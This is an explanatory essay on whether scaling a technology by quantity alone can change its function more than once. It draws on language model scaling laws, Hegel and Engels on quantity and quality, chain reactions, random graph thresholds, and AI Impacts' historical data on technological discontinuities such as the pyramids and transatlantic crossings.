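# Can scaling up a technology transform it more than once?

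## What does it mean for quantity alone to transform a technology?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, but otherwise much like it. GPT-3 could take on a task after seeing a few examples of it, or none. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2. The same program could summarise documents, write computer code, draft essays and hold a conversation. Developers have kept enlarging such models, and well-informed people disagree about whether another hundredfold increase would do as much as that one.

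The disagreement dates back to GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 meeting where researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed the model. Participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from a larger model and more text. One compared the steadiness of the gains to a law of physics, and several expected the trend to continue far beyond GPT-3. Yet the summary lists as an open question whether scale would bring causal reasoning and common sense or other techniques would be necessary.

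In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Patel that he doubts a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His successor, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from simply training a predictor on a very large body of data. Both could be right, since a model might keep getting better at prediction without becoming useful for anything new.

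*The Alchemy of Scale Transformation*, an essay on the computer industry in The Chip Letter, says that a change in the scale of a thing changes its nature. This idea has a slogan, "quantity has a quality all its own", which people usually credit to Joseph Stalin, though he probably had nothing to do with it. The military historian Pennington (2016), in *Was the Russian Military a Steamroller?*, writes that Stalin never said it, and that people believe he did because it fits their picture of the Red Army. On the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mullins (2021), in *quantity/quality*, traced the wording no further back than June 1978, when *Science* quoted Ruth Davis, then a research official at the US Department of Defense. It spread quickly from 1980, often under Lenin's name. Goranson (2021), in *quantity/quality*, thought Lenin unlikely, given how much of his work exists in translation,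 and pointed to a similar line in a 1912 book by the philosopher Henri Bergson. A Soviet author sounds plausible because Marxist philosophy took a law of this kind from Hegel, which the Marxists Internet Archive's *Encyclopedia of Marxism* illustrates with water turning into ice.

### Four terms

A *scale-up* is a large increase, usually tenfold or more, in the size, number or amount of something already in use. It happens by *quantity alone* if the design and working principle stay the same. A bakery that goes from one oven to ten, with the same kind of oven and the same recipe, has scaled up by quantity alone. If the baker instead buys a conveyor oven that bakes continuously, the bakery has still scaled up, but the new design accounts for some of the extra bread.

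A *discontinuity* is a jump on a measured trend that puts it many years ahead of where past progress would have taken it. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from the research group AI Impacts, gives an example in which a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group ignores jumps of less than ten years and calls those of a hundred or more large. The result depends on which past trend the researchers extend, and they choose that trend by judgement, so they also record whether the earlier data were regular enough for the jump to count as a clear break.

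A *change of function* occurs when a technology becomes able to do a kind of thing it could not usefully do before. For example, people shown two photographs a second see a slide show, but at twenty-four a second, the usual rate of cinema film, they see movement, even though each picture is still. Somewhere between the two rates is a *threshold*, the amount at which an effect appears or becomes useful.

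Discontinuities and changes of function need not go together. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the Burj Khalifa in Dubai put the record for building height about 90 years ahead of its trend, but people live and work in it much as they do in other towers. The reverse happened with transatlantic cables. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in their total capacity between 1956 and 2018, yet over that period the traffic went from a few dozen telephone calls at a time to video on demand. (The cables also went from copper to glass fibre, so this was not growth by quantity alone.) People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same history, depending on whether they look for jumps on a graph or for new uses.

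### What grows when a language model grows

A language model consists of many simple, connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number, and these numbers make up most of the model's *parameters*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, an increase of about two *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts each next word or part of a word (a "token") in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and it rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text.

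A model's size and the amount of text it is trained on can grow at different rates. According to Tamkin and colleagues, GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but only about 14 times as much text (570 gigabytes against 40). "A hundredfold scale-up" is therefore ambiguous unless the quantity is specified. Inside OpenAI the phrase served as a rough unit, and the notes *GPT 4.5* quote a remark that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold step. The three steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would multiply to a factor of a million. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) reports the same growth in pretraining between those two models.

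Developers judge pretraining by its *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm, −ln *p*. If the model was certain of the right word the result is 0; if it gave the word an even chance, 0.69; if one chance in ten, 2.30. The loss is the average over all *n* tokens in a test text:

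loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Some developers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

A *scaling law* is an observed formula that links loss to model size, data or training compute. In its simplest form it is a power law, loss = *a* / *C*ᵇ, where *C* is the training compute and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to past models. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by the same fraction. If, for example, that fraction is nine tenths and the loss starts at 3.00, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.43, an improvement of 0.57. A second hundredfold increase lowers it to 1.97, an improvement of 0.46, and takes a hundred times as much computation as the first. *Diminishing returns* means that each further equal increase,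 here an equal multiplication, yields less than the one before.

Such a formula doesn't mark a point at which a new ability appears. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that its loss was at most slightly off the curve set by smaller models, so the loss did not jump, whatever changed in how people used the model. Researchers long thought that loss was an unreliable guide to performance on actual tasks, but Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law also describes accuracy on several popular tests, provided that the ratio of training text to parameters stays fixed. Even when a score rises smoothly, it may at some point become good enough for people to rely on the model, and that point depends on the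 job as well as the model.

Developers can also increase quantities other than model size and data. They can give a model more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. They can raise *inference compute*, the computation a trained model uses while answering; *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes this as trading more computation for better performance. And they can run more copies of the model together on one task.

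These other quantities have mattered a good deal lately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training, while recent ones have come increasingly from training after that stage and from computation at the time of use. At OpenAI the change goes back at least to mid-2023, when early results convinced the team that it could scale up the training of models that reason in steps, as Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind*. Whether this is still "scaling" is partly a matter of words. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever described a transition from one type of scaling to another, then moments later said he would not even call it scaling. Here it counts as an increase in a different quantity, one that became worth increasing only after somebody found a method that worked.

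### Three possible answers

Scaling up may transform a technology only once, as it did with film. At 48 or 120 pictures a second, movement looks smoother, but the audience is still watching a film. Other technologies would support this answer if, after changing function, they grew by several more factors of ten and became only cheaper, faster or better at what they already did. Language models would support it if their loss kept falling while the kinds of work people could give them stayed the same.

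*Recurrence* means that a later increase in the same quantity changes the technology's function again. This could happen if different uses have different thresholds and steady growth crosses them one after another. Showing it would require at least two changes of function as a single quantity grows and the design stays the same. The cleanest test is to compare models that differ in little besides size, like the eight that Brown and colleagues trained, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were each trained on 300 billion tokens. Correctly predicting what the next larger model could do would be even stronger evidence.

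The jump might also recur only when a new method or a different quantity is introduced. A film camera that takes thousands of pictures a second makes something new possible, a clear view of a bullet in flight, but only if someone plays the pictures back far more slowly than the camera took them. In AI, the evidence would be an ability that did not appear as the old quantity grew but did appear after a change of method, or one that appeared without any growth in the old quantity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This offers some support for the idea, but it is one pair of models, and a higher score is not in itself a change of function.

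The effects of method and quantity are often hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some techniques help mainly in large models. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Separating the effects requires knowing how the old method performs at the new scale and how the new method performs at the old scale, and developers rarely publish either. The effect of having more data is also hard to isolate, because the data also get better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and text collections from different years in small training runs. They found that between 2019 and 2025, improved data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12,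 while improved models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

For this reason, the most striking recent evidence is less conclusive than it might seem. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of pretraining loss for its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka takes it as confirmation that pretraining has not levelled off, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. But the chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against training compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently rather than using more of it. If that is also true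 of the falling loss, much of the fall is not due to quantity alone.

Loose definitions can also decide the question in advance. If every new use counts as a change of function, repeated transformations will appear everywhere. Quantity alone will never seem sufficient if every engineering adjustment counts as a new method, since even ten ovens need more wiring than one. A fair test must count a new use only if it is different in kind and useful in practice. It must also treat a redesign as evidence that quantity alone was not enough only if enlarging the old design would not have worked.

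## How can more of the same produce something new, and how many times?

The philosophical law behind the slogan about quantity and quality was from the start a claim about repeated change. In *Science of Logic* (1812–1816), the German philosopher Hegel describes a thing that can vary in amount within a certain range and stay the same kind of thing. Beyond that range it turns into something else, which has its own range with another change at the end of it, "and so on to infinity". Hegel calls this series a nodal line. It can be pictured as a knotted string, where the knots are changes in kind and the stretches between them are changes in amount.

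Hegel's examples include chemical mixtures and a growing state, whose laws and constitution, he says, take on a different significance as the number of citizens rises. The example people remember is water, which stays liquid as it cools and then freezes, without gradually thickening first.

If Hegel was right, such changes can recur endlessly, but he did little to establish this. The philosopher McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, found that Hegel never justified his basic idea, that a thing loses a quality when some amount passes a limit. Hegel argued instead that things counted together must have a quality in common, then carried on as if he had proved his basic idea. McTaggart also noticed that the argument doesn't need an endless series. Hegel uses the series to show that something must stay the same underneath all the changes, and a short one would show that just as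 well.

By a "leap" from one quality to the next, Hegel meant a change of function, which need not appear as a jump on a graph. McTaggart explains that the change is always instantaneous because a thing either has a quality or lacks it. If "bald" is a yes-or-no matter, a man who loses his hairs one at a time becomes bald with the loss of a single hair, though the count falls by only one each time.

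Hegel's followers looked for evidence of the law. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Engels defended it against the writer Eugen Dühring, who had called it confused and hazy. Engels pointed out that water at normal pressure changes state at 0°C and again at 100°C. This is real recurrence, since the same substance changes in kind twice as its temperature steadily rises. The next change comes only when steam is a couple of thousand degrees hotter and its molecules break up in large numbers.

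Engels also used families of carbon compounds in which each member has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last. The paraffins start with methane, a gas, and the largest then known, with sixteen carbon atoms, was a solid that melted at 21°C. Engels counted a new quality at every step, but the boiling points he gives for a similar family, the fatty acids, rise fairly steadily (100, 118, 140, 162 and 175°C). At room temperature, the paraffins change state only twice along the series, from gas to liquid and from liquid to solid. The fifteen steps from methane to the largest paraffin therefore include fifteen transformations if every new compound counts as one, or two if only changes of state count.

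Another of his examples comes from Marx, who held that a sum of money can become capital only above a certain size. If each labourer works eight hours a day for his own wages and four for his employer, an employer with two labourers can live only as well as one of them. To live twice as well and reinvest half of the surplus, he needs eight labourers. This is a threshold, but it is eight only because of the living standard and rate of saving Marx chose, and an employer who spent less on himself would need fewer.

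Engels ends with Napoleon's account of fighting the Mamelukes, the cavalry of Egypt, who rode superbly but lacked discipline. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and a hundred of each were equal. Three hundred Frenchmen could usually beat 300 Mamelukes, and 1,000 always beat 1,500. Engels's explanation is that discipline works through close formation and planned manoeuvres, which take a minimum number of men. So one Frenchman was worth less than two thirds of a Mameluke in a skirmish and more than one and a half in a large battle. His relative value passed one only once, at about a hundred men a side, and Napoleon gives no sign that 100,000 Frenchmen would have gained an advantage of yet another kind. (These are also a general's round numbers, and nobody counted them in a trial.)

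Engels shows that changes in amount can lead to changes in kind, sometimes more than once, but not that another change in kind always follows. Neither he nor Hegel offers a way to work out at what amount the next one would occur.

### New properties at each level of size

The physicist Philip Anderson addressed this question in a 1972 essay, *More Is Different*, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has since applied to machine learning. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) credits Anderson with crystallising the idea of *emergence*, that new properties appear at each level of complexity. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic physical laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out chemistry, or that knowing chemistry is enough to work out how living cells behave.

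His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens about thirty billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it turns inside out a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A molecule of about forty atoms, such as a sugar, never turns inside out in practice, so it stays left-handed or right-handed.

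Here a rate falls step by step as the molecules get larger, until they have a lasting property that the smallest one lacks. No single size marks the change. Anderson explains that transitions become perfectly sharp only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles, which only large objects approach closely. The molecules also differ in composition, so the change doesn't come from quantity alone.

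Beyond single molecules, Anderson described a hierarchy of sciences running from particle physics through chemistry and cell biology to psychology and the social sciences, with new laws and concepts at each level. If each level counts as a transformation, there have been at least half a dozen. But he worked out the mechanism only for the lower levels and called his ideas about the higher ones speculation. He allowed that there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex biological or cultural ones.

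Producing something new also takes more than additional material. A salt crystal the size of a house is still a salt crystal. A living cell is much smaller, but it has DNA, which stores information, and parts that do different jobs. In his survey *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) describes how letters make up words, words make up sentences, and sentences make up literature, and remarks that in this case an outside agent does the assembling. Technologies are similar, because engineers usually have to decide how to organise the larger system.

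McKenzie defines emergence as novelty, meaning that a whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie notes that nobody has shown suddenness or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for emergence, though researchers often assume that emergent properties must appear suddenly or unpredictably. Unpredictability is common, however. Anderson pointed out that physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some cold materials, for thirty years before they managed it. They already knew the effect existed, and predicting it from the laws alone would have been even harder.

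### A threshold that can be crossed once

In a chain reaction, the mechanism is simple enough to calculate. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. Some escape from the material, some stick in other nuclei without effect, and some cause further splittings. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. If there are 1,000 splittings to begin with, then *g* generations later there are

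1,000 × *k*ᵍ

After fifty generations, about five are left if *k* is 0.9, and there are about 117,000 if *k* is 1.1. The threshold is exactly 1, where the reaction neither grows nor dies out.

More material raises *k* because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through the surface. Doubling the radius of a ball of uranium multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. The amount of material at which *k* reaches 1 is the critical mass. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists critical mass among the features that may help explain why nuclear weapons were such an abrupt advance.

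Past the critical mass, extra material still raises *k*, but only towards the value it would have if no neutrons escaped. A larger *k* means faster growth, but the change from a dying reaction to a growing one happens only at *k* = 1. Reactor engineers also have to watch for a second threshold. Fewer than one in a hundred neutrons emerge after a delay of seconds or more, and these make a reactor slow enough to control. When *k* is slightly less than one per cent above 1, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and it speeds up enormously. The two groups of neutrons give the reaction two thresholds, very close together, and there are no others.

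An experimenter can see the critical mass coming. Below it, a single splitting leads on average to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

splittings, counting itself. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Someone who adds material bit by bit and plots one divided by this total will see the line fall towards zero, and can extend it to find where the threshold lies. The same measurements give no hint of a later jump, and in this case there is none to find.

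### A series of thresholds

The mathematicians Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, studied a system with many thresholds. A *graph* is a set of points with links between some of them. Their process starts with *n* points and no links, then repeatedly links a pair chosen at random. Only the number of links, *N*, changes, so any new properties of the graph come from quantity alone.

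They define a threshold in terms of very large graphs. Suppose *A* is a number of links that depends on *n*, such as the square root of *n*. *A* is the threshold for a property if, as *n* grows, the chance that the graph has the property goes to 0 when *N*/*A* goes to 0, and to 1 when *N*/*A* grows without limit. This definition fixes the threshold's order of magnitude, and for some properties they could locate it much more exactly.

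When a million points are linked at random, the first few hundred links almost all form isolated pairs. Groups of three start to appear at around 1,000 links, groups of four at around 10,000 and groups of five at around 32,000. Erdős and Rényi prove that, among *n* points, the threshold number of links for loop-free groups of *m* points is *n* raised to the power (*m* − 2)/(*m* − 1).

The most dramatic change comes at *n*/2, or 500,000 links. With 400,000 links, the largest cluster typically has a couple of hundred points. With 600,000, it has about 314,000. The reason is the same as in a chain reaction. Start at any point and follow its links outwards. Each new point leads on to about *c* = 2*N*/*n* others, and this number acts as the multiplication factor. Below 1 the search soon runs out of new points, and above 1 it can spread through a large part of the graph. The share *s* of all points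 in this *giant component* satisfies

*s* = 1 − e^(−*cs*)

which for *c* = 1.2 gives 0.314. Even so, the cluster's share grows from zero without a jump as *c* passes 1. It just grows very fast.

At 600,000 links, more than two thirds of the points are still outside the giant component. Connecting all of them takes far more links, because the last obstacle is the occasional point that has none. The chance that a given point has no links is about e^(−*c*), so the expected number of such points is *n* × e^(−*c*). This falls to one when *c* equals the natural logarithm of *n*, which for a million points is 13.8. The graph then has ½ *n* ln *n* links, or 6.9 million. Erdős and Rényi (1959), in *On random graphs I*, had already worked out how sharp this threshold is. With ½ *n* ln *n* + *yn* links, the probability that the whole graph is connected approaches

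e^(−e^(−2*y*))

The figure is below 0.1 per cent at 5.9 million links, 37 per cent at 6.9 million and 87 per cent at 7.9 million.

A further change occurs when any two points are at most two steps apart, meaning that every pair without a direct link shares a neighbour. Let *p* be the share of all possible links that exist. A third point is linked to both members of a given pair with probability *p*². There are about *n* such points, so the chance that none of them connects the pair is about e^(−*np*²). There are about *n*²/2 pairs, so the expected number with no common neighbour falls to one half when *np*² = 2 ln *n*. For a million points, this gives a *p* of about 0.0053, or 2.6 billion links.

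| Change | Links needed | For a million points | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three appear | *n*^(1/2) | 1,000 | |
| Groups of four appear | *n*^(2/3) | 10,000 | 10 |
| Groups of five appear | *n*^(3/4) | 32,000 | 3.2 |
| Giant component appears | *n*/2 | 500,000 | 16 |
| All points connected | ½ *n* ln *n* | 6.9 million | 14 |
| Any two points within two steps | ½ *n*² × √(2 ln *n* / *n*) | 2.6 billion | 380 |
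| Every pair directly linked | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 500 billion | 190 |

After the giant component appears, each further change requires many more links. If the number of links grew tenfold every ten years, full connection would come about 11 years after the giant component, and the two-step graph about 26 years after that. Anyone who judged by the earlier intervals would expect the next change years too early.

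The widening gaps are not a general law, however. The small groups appear at shrinking multiples, and the table leaves out other changes. For example, at roughly 150 million links, between full connection and the two-step graph, any two points are within three steps of each other. The gaps do widen consistently for distance alone. Going from three steps to two takes about 17 times as many links, and going from two steps to one takes 190 times as many. The series ends there because every pair is linked.

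Whether each of these changes the graph's function depends on what the graph is for. In a network that carries messages, the giant component lets large numbers of strangers reach one another, and full connection extends this to everybody. Delivering every message within two steps is only quicker, unless messages can't survive a third step. It may also be impractical, since each point would need more than 5,000 links on average. The course notes *Random Graphs* remark that a graph with a fixed *p* is too richly connected to be interesting, with every point within two steps of every other, while many real networks are much sparser.

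All of these thresholds can be calculated in advance because the rule for adding links is known. Erdős and Rényi suggested that such graphs might be a simplified model for the growth of railway, road or electricity networks, but only if links were added by a more realistic rule than random choice. Nobody has such a rule for most technologies.

### When something becomes good enough to use

A jump can also occur when nothing in the technology changes abruptly. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplanes had flown since 1903, but at first only for hundreds of feet, and crossing the ocean nonstop meant flying about 1,600 miles. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in around 16 hours, at about four times the average speed of the fastest passenger liner. According to Grace, the jump happened because planes had been getting faster all along, but their speed could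 not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross.

Grace supports this by comparing the Wright brothers' first plane with ocean liners. The plane's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it had been able to fly across the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. The jump in 1919 was therefore large because sixteen years of progress in speed entered the record all at once. Engineers had redesigned planes many times in those years, so although the case illustrates how a threshold of usefulness works, it isn't evidence that quantity alone can reach one.

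More range could produce the same effect again on longer routes, and in principle each wider ocean is another threshold. But the thresholds soon run out, because no two places on Earth are more than about 12,450 miles apart, less than eight times the distance Alcock and Brown had to cover. The later changes would also be alike, with planes overtaking ships on one more route each time. By the strict test, which counts a new use only if it is different in kind, the change in 1919 might be the only one that qualifies.

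For thresholds of this sort, a forecaster needs to know what the use requires and how fast the technology is approaching it. Grace argues that people could have foreseen the next great jump in speed across the Atlantic, which came with the first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it travels fast. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees that lands a distance *d* away covers the ground at a speed of

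√(*gd*/2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 8,000 miles an hour, and the early missiles in fact travelled at about 11,000. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds. Anyone following both could have predicted that the first rocket to cross an ocean would break the record for delivering a weapon by a huge margin. This was a second jump on the same record, but it took a different machine, so it was not recurrence for the aeroplane.

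### Comparing the mechanisms

Someone who has seen a single jump usually can't tell which of these mechanisms produced it. A giant component forming in a graph and a chain reaction starting in uranium follow the same mathematics at the threshold, but the graph goes on to change in further ways, while the uranium hardly does. The size of the first jump doesn't help predict later ones either. The Atlantic record jumped in 1919 because planes had previously lacked the range to cross, and we can infer little from that about what a plane with ten times the range would be good for. Predicting another jump requires knowing either the rule by which the system grows or a list of uses and what each requires.

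| Mechanism | Number of jumps | Spacing | Could one predict the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New level of organisation (Anderson) | Many in nature, usually with a new structure at each | No known rule | Rarely, even with all the basic laws in hand |
| Single threshold (chain reaction) | One, or two close together | Less than one per cent in *k* between the two | Yes, from measurements below the critical mass |
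| Series of thresholds (random graph) | Several, until every pair has a link | Uneven: 14-fold, then 380-fold, after the giant component | Yes, by calculation from the linking rule |
| Threshold of usefulness (Atlantic flight) | At most one for each use with its own requirement | Depends on the uses, such as the widths of oceans | Yes, if the requirement is known and progress is steady |

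## How often has one technological jump been followed by another?

For most technologies, nobody has a rule of growth or a complete list of the uses still out of reach, so a forecaster has to rely on history. The broadest survey is the AI Impacts study, summarised by Grace in April 2020, that supplied the figure for the Burj Khalifa. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the power of explosives. It counts discontinuities, whether or not they changed what people could do.

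These trends came from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, which the researchers collected through questions on Facebook and Quora, a reward on their own website and image searches for abrupt graphs. They set aside the cases for which they found no data. AI Impacts acknowledges that this skews the sample heavily towards large jumps, so its frequencies are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. The share of jumps followed by another is probably too high as well, because a technology that had jumped twice had two chances to be noticed.

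### Converting a jump into years

In the earlier example of a machine that reached 800 units, the record had been rising linearly, by a fixed amount each year. At each new record, the researchers decide whether past progress looks more like linear growth or exponential growth, which adds a constant percentage each year.

The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, shows how the conversion works for exponential growth. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it compared her with the largest British warships, using an old measure of cargo capacity. The record warship measured 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, which gives a growth rate of

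ln(3,853 / 1,522) / 218 = 0.00426

or 0.43 per cent a year. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons. At the old rate, an increase of that size would have taken

ln(22,990 / 3,853) / 0.00426 = 419 years

It took three, so the discontinuity is 416 years. This figure depends heavily on the shape of the trend. A straight line through the same two warships rises by less than 11 tons a year, and would make the discontinuity nearly 1,800 years.

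AI Impacts calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judges it a clear break from the earlier trend. Even a *large* jump, equal to a hundred years or more of progress at the earlier rate, may not be robust if the earlier records are few or erratic.

### Counting second jumps

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, 15 had a large one, and 12 (about a third) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps: the first Egyptian pyramid, the Great Eastern, the transatlantic telegraphs of 1858 and 1866, a German long-range gun, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge in New York, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. Grace expects the data to contain errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

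Jumps were most common in trends in object size, which averaged over five each, compared with around two across all trends. Even in this sample, most progress was gradual, and large, robust jumps made up only 14 per cent of total progress on average.

A large jump was followed by another in ten of 15 trends (67 per cent), counting those in which at least two records, at different dates, each represented a hundred years or more of earlier progress. If both jumps must also be robust, the figure is only two of 12 (17 per cent).

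The table lists the ten trends. Robust jumps are in italics, and the figures in brackets are years of earlier progress.

| Record | Large jumps | What produced the later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1493 (1,465), *1858 (2,085)*, *1866 (1,335)* | A telegraph cable, then a better cable |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 1493 (1,465), *1919 (351)*, *1957 (about 500)* | An aeroplane, then a missile |
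| Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 1493 (1,465), *1919 (351)* | An aeroplane |
| Longest bridge span | 1430 (2,230), 1834 (403), *1931 (132)* | Suspension bridges again, with new materials and theory |
| Books produced per century | 900 (162), 1200 (135), 1500 (180), 1550 (139) | More copying by hand, then printing, then more printing |
| Greatest altitude of an object | 1784 (1,032), 1803 (1,693), *1918 (227)*, 1942 (120) | A higher balloon, then a gun, then a rocket |
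| Tallest structure ever (two trends, with and without masts held up by cables) | *2650 BC (8,500)*, 2610 BC (1,100), 1884 (106), 1889 (9,400) | A taller pyramid, then a stone monument, then an iron tower |
| Tallest freestanding structure at the time | *2650 BC (8,500)*, 2610 BC (1,100), 1569 (138), 1874 (224), 1876 (307) | A taller pyramid, then church spires |
| Tallest building | 1908 (383), 1909 (320) | Another skyscraper |

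These ten cases are not independent, because three trends concern crossing the Atlantic, four concern tall structures, and the same events appear in several of them. Grouping the trends by subject leaves nine areas with a large jump, and five of those had another.

In eight of the ten trends, at least one later jump used much the same approach as the one before. This is some evidence that more of the same can work twice, but it is weaker than it looks because many of the advances were small. The Metropolitan Life Tower of 1909 was only 14 per cent taller than the Singer Building, which had set the record a year earlier. It counts as a 320-year jump because AI Impacts measured it against a trend that began in 1221. The researchers generally recognise a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row, so when a technology starts to grow faster, its next record is likely to count as a second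 jump even if it is an ordinary step at the new pace.

Requiring both jumps to be robust creates the opposite problem. After one enormous jump, nobody can say with confidence how the trend should continue, so the next advance is unlikely to count as a clear departure from it. Grace leaves out the second of the great pyramids for this reason. Neither 67 nor 17 per cent is a good estimate of the chance that a technology will jump again.

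Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to start from the 20 trends that had a jump of some size. In 14 of them, or 70 per cent, a jump coincided with a sharp change in the rate of progress. Part of this overlap comes from the method, because records set at a new rate look like jumps when compared with the old rate.

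Progress in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, made a large jump and then sped up. Physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related one worked above 90 degrees, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The new approach led to a run of further records, but researchers set them by changing the recipe, and a larger piece of the same ceramic would not have helped.

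### The pyramids

The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Around 2650 BC the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres high. Four taller pyramids followed within about a century, ending with the Great Pyramid at 146.5 metres.

The 8,500-year figure for the first jump rests on only two earlier records. One is a Mesopotamian temple platform listed in the data as 13 metres tall, but Grace suspects that the temple on top made it about twice that height. Doubling the recorded height would cut the jump to about 1,800 years, which is still very large.

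The later pyramids differed from the first in design as well as size. Even the three attributed to the pharaoh Sneferu differ in design, reflecting both engineering failures and advances during construction (World Economic Forum, 2019). But all the pyramids worked the same way, as a heap of stone that is widest at the bottom, and all served as royal monuments. The Egyptians broke the size record several times in a row, but the pyramids' function did not change after the first of these scale-ups.

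Nobody built anything taller than the Great Pyramid for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nobody exceeded its height by more than a fifth until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. One reason may be that doubling a pyramid's height without changing its shape takes eight times as much stone. The Great Pyramid weighs an estimated 6 million tonnes, so one as tall as the 300-metre Eiffel Tower would weigh more than 50 million.

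Building higher eventually required other kinds of structure. In an article for History.com, Ott writes that cathedral builders reached new heights by using pointed arches and flying buttresses, which are external supports for the walls. Lincoln Cathedral's spire rose only about 9 per cent higher than the Great Pyramid, but without a huge mass of stone underneath. The Eiffel Tower used an open frame of iron.

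The size of the Eiffel Tower's jump in height depends on which structures count. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the tower roughly ten thousand years ahead of the previous trend if the record includes everything ever built, but only 54 years ahead if it includes just the structures standing at the time. In the all-time series, the record had risen by an average of 1.4 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC. In the other series, some old spires had been lost and new ones had recently been setting records again, so the trend was 2.2 metres a year since 1874.

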